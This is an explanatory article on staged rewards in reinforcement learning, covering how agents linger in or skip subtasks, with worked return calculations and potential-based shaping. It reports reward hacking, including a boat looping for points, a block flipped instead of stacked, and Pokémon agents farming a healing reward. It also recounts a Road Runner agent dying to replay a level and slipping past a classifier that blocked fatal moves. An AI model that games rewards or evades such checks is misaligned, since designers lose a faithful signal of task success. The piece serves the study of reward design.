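# Agents that linger in or skip intermediate subtasks under learned staged rewards

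## What staged rewards are and the two ways agents fail under them

Many tasks consist of stages, or subtasks, that must happen in a certain order. A robot that stores an object in a drawer must open the drawer, put the object in and close the drawer again. A staged reward is a numerical training signal that an artificial agent receives for reaching, being in or advancing through stages, whether or not it ever finishes the task. Designers use staged rewards because agents often fail to learn long tasks without them. But an agent trained with them may linger, staying in an intermediate stage because that earns more reward than finishing. It may also skip, receiving the reward for a later stage without having done an earlier one that the task requires.

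### Basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do by trial and error. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe it as a cycle in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment (for the robot, the positions of its arm, the drawer and the object), picks an action (a small movement of the arm) and receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy towards whatever has earned more reward, without showing the agent the right action.

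"More" refers to the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones marked down:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a typical setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward received now.

An episode is one attempt from start to end. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard software library for training environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. It terminates when the agent reaches a state, usually success or failure, after which no more reward can be earned, and it is truncated when a time limit cuts it off. The difference affects learning because, at a time limit, many algorithms fill in an estimate of the reward the agent would have gone on to earn. An agent that is collecting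 steady reward when it reaches the time limit therefore learns as though that reward would continue.

### Why designers pay for stages

The simplest reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 at every other step, so all failures score the same. A robot that opens the drawer and then drops the object gets 0, just like one that waves its arm in the air. An untrained arm will almost never open, fill and close a drawer by luck, so training has no basis for favoring one early attempt over another. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a success-only reward was enough on mazes, which the models could already solve fairly often, but gave little signal on the puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, where success started near zero.

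Even when agents succeed by luck, they must still learn which of their many actions led to the success, a problem called credit assignment. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) studied tasks in which a required step earns no reward. In their grid world, four agents must block coloured laser beams for one another to reach the exits. The agents are rewarded for collecting gems and reaching exits, but not for getting past a laser. Two methods designed to exploit subgoals did no better there than an ordinary algorithm already known to fail. On another map, the researchers rewarded the team the first time each agent crossed each laser in an episode, and the agents learned a good policy much faster. Delaying that reward by up to four steps made the policies worse, although the number of rewards stayed the same.

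Intermediate rewards help more on longer tasks. On long household tasks in simulation, *ERA* (2025) raised average success from 46 to 60 per cent by adding them to the outcome reward. On short manipulation tasks, the quickest of which took four or five steps, the effect was much smaller.

### Three forms of payment

Suppose the robot has 200 steps per episode. In a competent run, it opens the drawer at step 20, puts the object inside at step 50 and closes the drawer at step 80, which completes the task and ends the episode.

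A **level reward** gives the agent a reward at every step based on how far the task has progressed. A robot putting an object in a drawer, for example, receives nothing at first, 1 per step while the drawer is open, 2 per step while the object is in the open drawer, and 3 on closing it. Mu, Liu and Su (2024) use this scheme, with a reward of k at every step in stage k, as a baseline for *DrS*, a method for learning rewards from stages. Many practical rewards include a level term alongside other terms. The pick-and-place reward in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) combines a penalty equal to the gripper's distance from the object, a term that switches on with a stable grasp, and a term for progress towards the goal.

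An **increment reward** is the change in progress between one step and the next, Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where Φ is the progress score. If the stages of the drawer task are scored 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, then opening, filling and closing the drawer each give a reward of 1/3, waiting gives 0, and taking the object out again gives −1/3. *Grana* (2026) trains robot policies on changes in the progress that a learned model predicts. Potential-based shaping, a related technique with a formal guarantee, differs in that it multiplies Φ(next state) by a discount factor.

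There is some dispute about whether this form is safe. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives from the formula that a discounting agent will reach a high-progress state and stagnate there. But the derivation assumes that the episode never ends, so it omits the last term of the sum. That term is part of the reward for finishing when an episode ends at completion. With exact scores, the drawer robot still gains by closing the drawer, since waiting earns zero and closing earns a discounted 1/3.

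A **milestone bonus** is a fixed reward for entering a new stage, such as 1 each for opening the drawer, placing the object, and closing the drawer. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) used milestone bonuses in the video game Minecraft, with +1 for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond. Each item earns its reward only once per episode. Without such a rule, the drawer robot could open and shut an empty drawer until the time limit, collecting the opening bonus every time.

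### Lingering and skipping

The drawer robot lingers if it places the object and then holds still beside the open drawer, receiving a reward of 2 per step, because closing the drawer would end the reward. It also lingers if it repeatedly opens and shuts the drawer to collect bonuses, cycling through stages when it could have finished. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded hitting green blocks along the course. The boat went in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race.

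To see how an agent can skip a subtask, suppose the completion check requires only that the drawer be shut and the table be clear. The robot can pass without storing the object by sweeping it onto the floor and leaving the drawer shut. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar real case in a block-stacking task, where the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of picking it up and setting it on a blue one.

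An agent that omits a step has skipped it only if the task required that step. Mu and colleagues dropped single-door cabinets from their door-opening task because a robot could open them by kicking the side of the door, without grasping the handle. If the goal is only an open door, the kick is a legitimate shortcut. It is skipping only if the grasp is a prerequisite, meaning a stage that must have happened for the later one to count. The designer has to decide whether it is before anyone can call the behaviour a failure.

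Both failures are forms of reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as behaviour that maximises a proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. In a staged reward, the proxy is the reward given for individual subtasks.

### Bad incentives and failed exploration

A robot that stands in front of an open drawer may be lingering, or it may never have discovered what comes next. These look the same to an observer, but they can be told apart by comparing the return from stalling with the return from a completed episode, both calculated with the reward the agent actually receives. If the return from stalling is at least as high, the incentive is bad. If the return from completion is higher, the fault lies in exploration or learning.

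The same comparison works for skipping, with the shortcut in place of the stall. For the drawer robot at γ = 0.99, assuming that the faulty check also ends the episode, the returns come to:

| Payment | Finishes properly at step 80 | Waits from step 50, drawer open | Sweeps object off table at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Level reward | 54.1 | 115.8 | 2.7 |
| Increment reward | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
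| Milestone bonus | 1.87 | 1.42 | 0.90 |

Under the level reward, waiting yields about twice as much as finishing, but the robot has no reason to sweep the object away because doing so would stop the reward almost at once. The increment reward gives nothing for waiting but can encourage sweeping, because the robot receives the full reward early if the judge's progress score jumps from 0 to 1. The milestone bonus avoids both failures in this example because sweeping forfeits two of the three bonuses. That result depends on the bonus sizes, and if the closing bonus is raised to 10, sweeping comes out ahead, 9.0 to 5.9.

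Whether success ends the episode matters as much as the form of the reward. If the episode continued after completion and the level reward stayed at 3 per step, finishing properly would return 147, more than waiting would. Mu and colleagues argue that their rewards always encourage agents to reach the success state because it gives the highest reward. This argument requires that the agent stay there and keep collecting that reward. If success ends the episode, the highest reward per step may not give the highest return.

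*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) reports a stall of each kind. One agent had to find a goal in a grid of four rooms, with +1 at the goal, −0.002 per step and a limit of 800 steps. After 500,000 training steps it succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts on new layouts, and only when the goal was in the room where it started. Before discounting, wandering until the limit earns −1.6 and reaching the goal in 50 steps earns 0.9, so the reward favoured finishing, but the agent had not learned to cross between rooms. Giving it the coordinates of the doorways made no significant difference. Two separately trained skills, one for walking to a target and one for crossing a doorway, reached 55.5 per cent after about 100,000 steps, with considerable help from a hand-written plan for each layout.

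Nouri and colleagues' robot arm stalled for the other reason. It had to lift a cube to a target height, and an early version of the reward was based on absolute height at each step, so the arm hovered part-way up and accumulated reward without completing the lift. They then rewarded only height above the highest point so far in the episode, so hovering no longer added reward. With this change, 14 of 15 training runs of the single-policy agent met the success criterion, but the worst run ended with no successes.

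More exploration or guidance may help an agent that has not found the next stage, but it will not help one that lingers and may even reinforce the lingering. Krakovna and colleagues note that a better learning algorithm can find exploits that a poorer one misses.

Designers can also work out the comparison by hand before training. *Tev* (2026), which trains language agents on long tasks, adds partial credit, weighted by λ, to a reward of 1 for passing. A passing run earns 1 + λ and a failing run earns at most λ, so partial progress alone always earns less than completing the task.

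### When a model judges the stages

So far the drawer robot's reward has used hand-written checks, which are easy to write in a simulator because the program can read the drawer's position. A robot in a kitchen has to work from camera images, so designers increasingly use a model trained on demonstrations to judge how the robot is doing. The model can be a stage estimator, which classifies the current stage, or a progress model, which estimates how much of the task is done. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both, one to identify the stage and the other to score progress within it. In the experiments of *RoboReward* (2026), learned progress rewards trained robots nearly as well as true rewards did, while learned rewards based only on success did significantly worse.

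A learned reward can therefore fail in two ways. The rule that converts stage estimates into rewards can be bad even when the estimates are right. For example, with a level reward, the robot waits by the open drawer even if the stage estimator is perfect. The estimates can also be wrong, in which case returns are compared using mistaken scores even if the rule is sound. *Tev* acknowledges that, when every attempt in a group fails, training on partial progress is safe only because its measure of progress is exact.

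Exact measures of progress are hard to learn from images. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that progress depends on what has already happened, which a single image may not show. When a robot has several objects to put away, picking up the first can look nearly identical to picking up the second. The drawer task has the same problem, since a closed drawer looks the same from outside whether or not the object is in it.

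Training also pushes the agent into situations that the demonstrations never covered. Mu and colleagues tested a reward model that had learned only from a fixed set of recordings, without checking its scores against new attempts. Agents trained on it never succeeded in any of three families of manipulation tasks, which the researchers attribute to overfitting and to flaws in the reward that the agents easily exploited.

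## When waiting or circling pays more than finishing

Whether an agent lingers under a level reward depends on the reward r it receives for each step in the stage, the bonus B for completing the task, and the discount factor γ. Suppose that completion ends the episode and that the agent could complete the task now. If it does, it receives B. If it waits one step first, it receives r, and the bonus it collects a step later is worth only γB. Waiting is better when r + γB > B, which rearranges to

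r > (1 − γ)B

One step later the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it waits again, and without a time limit it never finishes. Waiting forever earns r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ), which is more than B exactly when r > (1 − γ)B, the same condition as before.

With the object already inside the open drawer, the drawer robot now receives 0.5 for every step in that position and a bonus B of 10 for closing the drawer, and γ is 0.99. Waiting forever is worth 0.5/0.01 = 50, five times the bonus, even though the bonus is twenty times the reward per step. For closing the drawer to be worth more than waiting forever, the reward per step would have to be below (1 − γ)B = 0.1. If 200 steps remain, waiting until the time limit is worth about 43, still more than four times the bonus.

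The 30 steps this robot takes to close the drawer don't affect whether finishing pays more than waiting, provided it keeps receiving 0.5 per step until the drawer is shut, because a waiting robot receives the same amount over those steps. If the per-step reward stops as soon as the robot starts to close the drawer, finishing is even less attractive, because a bonus of 10 that is 30 steps away is worth 7.4 after discounting.

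If there is a time limit, a robot that can see the clock and shut the drawer in one step gets its highest return, 44.6, by waiting 199 steps and shutting the drawer on the last. This would count as a success in an evaluation that measured only task completion. A robot that cannot see the clock cannot time its finish, so it does best by waiting throughout. If its learning algorithm also adds the reward it would have earned after the time limit, it learns to value waiting at 50 instead of 43.

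The same reward can lead the robot to finish the task or linger, depending on the discount factor γ. With r = 0.5 and B = 10, waiting forever and closing the drawer are worth the same at γ = 0.95. At 0.9, waiting forever is worth only 5, so the robot closes the drawer. At 0.999, waiting is worth 500, so it lingers. Choosing a low γ rarely solves the problem, because it also shrinks distant rewards. At 0.9, a reward 80 steps away is discounted to about 0.02 per cent of its original value, so a robot at the start of the drawer task would have almost no reason to work towards closing it. Designers therefore need values of γ near 1 for long tasks, and the condition for lingering is easiest to meet at those values.

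They can instead raise B above r/(1 − γ), which is 50 here. However, a large completion bonus also increases the reward a robot can get by fooling the completion check.

### Paying for the finished state, or charging for time

Another remedy is to let the episode continue after completion and keep giving reward. If the drawer robot receives 1 per step once the drawer is shut, finishing now is worth the bonus of 10 plus 99 from the steps that follow, against 50 for waiting. If c is the reward per step in the completed state, waiting wins only when r > (1 − γ)B + γc. The bonus then matters little, because even with B = 0, finishing wins if the completed state gives slightly more reward per step than the stage before it. Training takes longer, since every successful episode continues to the time limit after the drawer is shut.

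Subtracting a penalty k on every step that does not complete the task has the opposite effect, because it makes the stage less rewarding. The robot then waits when r − k > (1 − γ)B, so in the drawer example k must exceed 0.4 to prevent waiting. A small penalty, such as the 0.002 per step that Nouri and colleagues used in their grid of rooms, would only lower the value of waiting from 50 to 49.8.

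| r = 0.5, B = 10, γ = 0.99 | Finish now | Wait, no time limit | Wait, 200 steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion ends the episode | 10 | 50 | 43.3 |
| Completed state pays 1 per step | 109 (95.6 with 200 steps left) | 50 | 43.3 |
| Cost of 0.1 per step | 10 | 40 | 34.6 |
| Cost of 0.45 per step | 10 | 5 | 4.3 |

If failure also ends the episode, too large a penalty per step creates a different problem. With a penalty of 0.6 per step, waiting forever has a value of −10 and dropping the object on the floor has a value of 0, so a robot that has not yet learned to close the drawer does better by failing immediately.

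### How people trained in the field write such rewards

The inequality takes one line to check, but people who design rewards often don't do it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour each to train an agent on a small task in which it has to drink before eating. All 30 had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students. The agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is fed.

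Each participant set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. The researchers then computed the best policy under those numbers and compared its score with that of the best policy under the true objective. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent did when they were in opposite corners. The 53 per cent that failed include every way of getting the task wrong, so at most 53 per cent of the designs made staying at the water optimal.

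Two of the failures were certainly of that kind. One participant's reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being fed and not thirsty. The ranking is sensible, but an agent that keeps drinking at the water collects close to 0.5 per step. To earn more, it has to walk to the food, and it may become thirsty on the way and have to turn back. By a rough calculation, a round trip averages about 0.6 per step when the food is 3 steps away, so the trip is worth making, but only about 0.4 when the food is 9 steps away, so the agent does better to stay. The participant had remarked during the session that an agent might prefer to accumulate reward at the water.

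Another participant thought relieving thirst was better than relieving hunger, so they gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. The best policy under that reward was to drink forever.

Booth and colleagues trace these errors to how participants thought about reward. In the sessions, 83 per cent ranked the states from worst to best and turned the ranking into numbers, while only 30 per cent mentioned how reward would add up over time. Intermediate rewards were added by 97 per cent, although every available algorithm could learn the task from the true objective alone. The researchers cite an earlier search on a version of the task without a time limit, in which the best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. This pattern is safer because drinking still improves the agent's position, but standing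 at the water brings a small penalty on every step.

### Rewards that pay on every lap

An agent can also linger while moving. If it receives a bonus for each step towards the goal and no penalty for each step away, it can move back and forth to collect the bonus repeatedly. Klassen (2016), a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), gives a worked example. The agent moves along a line of four positions that leads to a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other move gives −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so each round trip between two neighbouring positions earns 1. The example has no discounting and no time limit, so enough round trips will earn more than any run to the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move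 back, each round trip loses 2 and the incentive disappears.

The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. In the first experiments, described in a passage quoted by Klassen, the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not punished for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward for about half of each lap and riding back without being penalised. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proposed the general remedy, potential-based shaping, in which moving away from the goal cancels the reward earned by moving towards it.

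Some retellings give a different cause. In *Shaping*, another set of lecture slides, Parr (2024) says that the designer rewarded balance and that the agent circled because it kept collecting that reward, while turning towards the goal would risk a fall. That would be a level reward, and by the inequality above it could produce the same behaviour, but it is not the reward Randløv and Alstrøm described.

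A second early example, from Ng, Harada and Russell, is a simulated soccer player. Its designers rewarded it for scoring and added a reward for touching the ball, since a player without the ball cannot score. In Parr's retelling, the agent "vibrates", touching the ball over and over and never trying to score. Parr adds that the two rewards are hard to balance. A bonus b that the agent collects every L steps is worth b/(1 − γᴸ) if it continues forever. At γ = 0.99, an agent that touches the ball on every second step therefore collects about 50 times the reward for a single touch. If a goal ends the episode, the reward for a touch must be less than a fiftieth of the reward for a goal, and a reward that small may be too weak to teach the agent to approach the ball.

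Milestone bonuses have the same weakness when the agent can earn them again. Suppose the drawer robot receives a reward of 1 each time it opens the drawer and needs 10 steps to shut it and open it again. Over a 200-step episode, repeated opening returns 7.3, while storing the object properly returns 1.87. Without a time limit, repeated opening would still return more than finishing even if each cycle took 57 steps.

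The CoastRunners racing boat described earlier was in such a loop. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the reward was the game's score, which the researchers had assumed would go with finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback, or transferring a sense of the goal from similar games, but reported no test of these on the boat. Counting each target only once would have removed the reason to stay in the lagoon.

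A rule against rewarding the same subtask twice has to hold even after the environment resets. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that eats seeds for points while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit, already known from earlier work, in which the agent lets itself be killed at a precise moment. It then repeats part of Level 1 and can collect the points there again. The researchers trained a classifier to block fatal moves, but the agent got past an early version by dying in a different way.

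In Road Runner, unlike in the boat race, the agent earns more by repeating Level 1 because Level 2 takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call this behaviour a local optimum that would never trap a human player. A skilled player may earn much more on Level 2 than the agent currently can. Comparing the loop with the agent's own attempts at finishing can therefore make a learning failure look like a bad incentive, so the fair comparison is with a competent run.

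### Withdrawing reward when progress is undone

In *Good Robot!*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated arm to stack four cubes or place them in a row. Their baseline reward gave 1 for each successful grasp and 1 for each successful placement, whether or not the action brought the stack closer to completion, so the arm could earn both rewards by taking the top cube off the stack and putting it back. In one training run, the arm kept grasping and placing the same object at the same spot. Its grasps succeeded 99 per cent of the time, but it completed no stacks or rows, even after the researchers reset the scene by hand. At its best, the baseline completed 13 per cent of attempts and needed more than 200 actions for each.

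The researchers then measured progress as the height of the stack or the length of the row relative to the target. An action that reduced progress received no reward, even if the grasp succeeded, and during training it also reset the scene. With both changes, success rose from 13 to 94 per cent, and the arm needed about 22 actions per attempt. Multiplying each reward by the current progress, so that the same grasp received a larger reward when the stack was taller, raised success to 97 per cent.

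Withdrawing the reward alone would not have stopped the loop. Removing the top cube would earn 0 and replacing it would still earn 1, so the arm would gain 1 on every round trip instead of 2. The reset stops the loop because the arm no longer has that stack to rebuild after knocking it down. Hundt and colleagues introduced the two changes together, so their results do not show how much each contributed. A designer who cannot reset the scene would also have to penalize the lost progress.

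### Paying each milestone once

The simplest way to stop a loop is to give the bonus for each milestone only once per episode, as in the Minecraft reward and the height rule for Nouri and colleagues' robot arm. The agent then gains nothing by returning to a milestone, so its total bonus is limited.

One-time bonuses can still change which route is best. Suppose a robot could finish now for a bonus of 10, or first make a 20-step detour past an optional milestone. At γ = 0.99, the delay reduces the discounted value of the completion bonus to 8.2, a loss of 1.8. If the milestone is worth more than 1.8 after discounting, the robot takes the detour. It still finishes, but by a longer route than the designer wanted. With many optional milestones, the detours can use up the whole episode.

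A recent case of both problems comes from *Pokémon Red*, a 1996 Game Boy game. The player travels between towns with a team of creatures that fight other creatures, and has to defeat the leaders of local gyms. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. The agents received a reward of 2 for each completed event, such as winning an important battle or advancing the story, and 0.005 for each map position they had not yet visited in the episode. A third reward depended on the creatures' levels. It counted each level beyond a combined total of 22 at a quarter of the usual rate, to discourage endless training against wild opponents. A fourth reward, for healing, was 2.5 times the fraction of its full health that each creature regained.

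The agent was rewarded for healing but not penalised for injury, so it could collect the reward repeatedly by letting a creature get hurt and healing it again. Restoring one creature from zero to full health earned 2.5, more than a story event. Agents that started with a creature called Bulbasaur learned to exploit this in a cave called Mt. Moon, where they fought wild Zubats. Zubats drain health from their opponents, and Bulbasaur used a move that drains it back. The two kept each other alive in nearly endless battles, and the agent collected a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a healing centre to collect the reward once more. These agents healed about 399 times per episode, compared with 13 for agents that started with the creature Squirtle. Although 94 per cent of the Bulbasaur agents got as far as the cave, none reached Cerulean City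 on the other side.

Pleines and colleagues also trained agents without the healing reward:

| Starting creature | Heals per episode, with reward | Heals per episode, without | Reached Cerulean City, with reward | Reached Cerulean City, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 12.8 | 1.5 | 85% | 91% |
| Charmander | 25.9 | 2.7 | 53% | 88% |
| Bulbasaur | 399.3 | 8.7 | 0% | 26% |

All three groups reached the city more often without the healing reward, but the researchers conclude that removing it generally made performance worse. The agents stopped visiting healing centres, where defeated players restart, so each defeat sent them much further back. They also did worse after entering Cerulean City. Squirtle agents beat the city's gym leader in 7 per cent of episodes, down from 27 per cent, and their completion rate for the quest that opens the way to the next city fell from 11 per cent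 to zero. Agents that chose their own starting creature reached Cerulean City in 45 per cent of episodes without the reward, down from 75 per cent. Each setting had five training runs, and results varied widely between them, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but Bulbasaur's fall from 399 heals to 9 is too large to explain that way. A remedy the researchers did not try could be to keep the healing reward and subtract the same amount for lost health. Agents would still be rewarded for healing, but they would gain nothing overall from being injured and healed again.

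The rewards that these agents could collect only once caused a different problem. Without the exploration reward, the agents barely left the first town and reached none of the milestones. When the researchers multiplied it by ten, 40 new map positions were worth as much as one event, down from 400. The agents avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking, and only 4 per cent beat the first gym leader, compared with 99 per cent at the original setting. They also explored less, visiting about 3,300 positions per episode compared with 4,300 for the baseline, probably because each completed event lengthens the episode by 2,048 steps and these agents completed few events. Before discounting, the baseline's behaviour would have earned more over the whole episode, even under the inflated reward.

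Discounting also distorted an early choice. Agents that could choose their starting creature consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against the first gym leader. Pleines and colleagues explain that picking any creature gives an immediate reward, but reaching Squirtle takes one more button press than reaching Charmander, and reaching Bulbasaur takes two more. At their discount factor of 0.997, delaying a reward of 2 by one step reduces its value by 0.006. The reward of 2 for beating the gym leader comes more than 3,000 steps later, so it is worth only about 0.0002 when the agent chooses. One extra button press therefore loses more discounted reward than winning the battle adds, even though the agent can collect each of these rewards only once.

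Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that agents trained on *Pokémon Red* often repeat actions, open menus over and over, or wander aimlessly. They added mechanisms to counter loops and repeated button presses, and a denser, hierarchical reward. Not all of these loops are lingering, because an agent that gets no reward for opening and closing a menu has no incentive to keep doing it.

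## What potential-based shaping guarantees and what it leaves open

Paying each milestone once or resetting the scene stops a loop that the designer has noticed. Potential-based shaping takes away the reward for looping in general, including loops nobody has thought of. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, as an estimate of how promising the state is, and adds this to the task reward at each step:

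F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition never changes which policies are optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. The result holds for any choice of potentials, even bad ones. They also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer can assume more about the environment.

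### Why the added rewards cancel

Take a run of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Discounted back to the start, the added rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂))

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took. If the task goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero. Either way only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot affect it because it does not choose where it starts. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every policy by Φ(s₀) and leaves their ranking unchanged. As Klassen notes, the gaps between policies also stay the same, so a near-optimal policy that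 falls 0.01 short of the best one still falls 0.01 short after shaping.

Suppose the drawer robot receives a task reward of 1 for closing the drawer on the object, the potential is 0.7 once the object is inside, and γ is 0.99. Each step of waiting adds 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.007, so waiting forever returns −0.007/0.01 = −0.7. Closing the drawer ends the episode at a potential of zero and returns 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. That is 1 more than waiting forever, the same difference as without shaping. If the designer had instead given the 0.7 as a level reward at each step, waiting forever would have returned 70.

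The robot gains nothing by taking the object out and putting it back, either. If an open, empty drawer has a potential of 0.4, taking the object out gives a shaping reward of −0.304 and putting it back gives 0.293. Discounted to the start of the loop, these add up to −0.014, the same as waiting for two steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) corrects a common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single steps in a loop can earn a large shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping, so potential-based shaping would have given Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent no incentive to ride in circles.

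The γ in the formula is easy to leave out. Under an increment reward without it, the robot gains 0.3 for putting the object in and loses 0.3 for taking it out one step later, but discounting reduces that loss to 0.297. Starting from the open, empty drawer, each round trip then earns 0.003, or about 0.15 in total if the robot repeats it forever. That is too little to matter here, but the rewards no longer cancel exactly. The γ must also be the same discount factor that the learning algorithm uses.

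### Other rewards can be safe in particular tasks

The converse still allows a staged reward that is not potential-based to be safe in a particular environment. For example, a level reward of 0.05 per step is not potential-based, but with a closing bonus of 10 it is below the threshold of 0.1 worked out earlier, so the robot still closes the drawer. The designer can be sure of this only by knowing the bonus, the discount factor and what the robot can do. As Bahrpeyma states the result, no form other than potential-based shaping is safe for all transition dynamics, meaning every possible rule by which actions lead from one state to the next. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result by showing that potential shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of information about the dynamics.

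Some newer methods widen the guarantee by using more information during training. Bahrpeyma describes one called ADOPS, which uses the agent's estimates of future reward to correct the added reward at every step. An action that is worse for the task then stays worse once the added reward is included. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, ADOPS kept the benefit of an exploration bonus, while earlier corrections modeled on potential-based shaping did no better than exploring without the bonus. The ADOPS guarantee assumes that training eventually settles on a stable policy.

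### Why the final potential must be zero

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of what happens when the potential is not zero at the end of an episode. An agent can end the episode in either of two states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first brings 100 + 10γ and entering the second brings 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second at any γ above about 0.1, even though it has no task reward. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward on the last step, but the same problem then arises one step earlier, because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials. The final state's potential has to be zero instead, though only in the run that ends there, and a run that passes through that state can use its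 normal potential.

With positive potentials, the rule subtracts the agent's accumulated potential on the last step. The robot gains 1 for closing the drawer and loses 0.7. If the potential were 2 instead, the closing step would return −1. Closing would still be the best choice, since waiting forever would return −2, but a robot early in training would experience finishing as a penalty. For this reason, Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, derive limits on the size of the potential. When the initial estimates are zero, it should be positive but smaller than the reward for reaching the goal. They add that the incentive to finish has to come from the task reward, because shaping cannot create one.

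The potential should usually be set to zero when an episode reaches its time limit, too. Suppose the potential is 2, 50 steps are left, and the designer forgets to do this. Waiting then returns 2 × 0.99⁵⁰ − 2 = −0.79, which is better than the −1 for closing, so the robot lingers even though the reward looks potential-based. Grześ applies the zero rule to whatever state the agent is in at the cut-off, as do Müller and Kudenko. The rule does not apply to an algorithm that adds an estimate of the reward after the cut-off. A correct estimate is already lower by the potential of the last state, so setting the potential to zero as well would subtract it twice.

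### Potentials that change, and potentials with a memory

The 1999 proof assumes a fixed potential, but a potential that a model learns alongside the agent keeps changing. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee still holds if the shaping reward uses each state's potential from the time the agent arrived there. The reward becomes γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t), where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The same value is then added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so the sum cancels as before. The potential does not have to converge, and Devlin and Kudenko tested agents with potentials that kept changing at random.

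A program can easily break this pairing. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose training raises the potential of the filled drawer from 0.7 to 0.9, and the program uses the new value for the state where a stored step ends but the old value for the state where it starts. A stored step of waiting now scores 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.191, when it should score −0.009. Bahrpeyma distinguishes this error from recomputing both potentials with the latest version. Recomputing both is sound for that version, but the agent then has to learn from a reward that changes with every update.

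Staged tasks often need a potential that depends on what has already happened. Ng, Harada and Russell handled a small case by adding the history to the state. In a grid world that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. The state recorded how many flags it had. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the steps needed to go straight to the goal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, reaching −4 after the fourth.

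In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) extended the proof to potentials that depend on all the states the agent has visited, in sequence. Their potential is a constant multiplied by the number of subgoals reached so far in the right order, so it stays high after the agent leaves a subgoal. A more obvious design, which gives a high potential only to the subgoal states themselves, worked poorly, as one would expect, because the agent loses the reward as soon as it moves on. With subgoals chosen by human participants, their version learned faster than every method they compared it with in two navigation tasks and a pick-and-place task.

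### Subtracting the bonuses only after success

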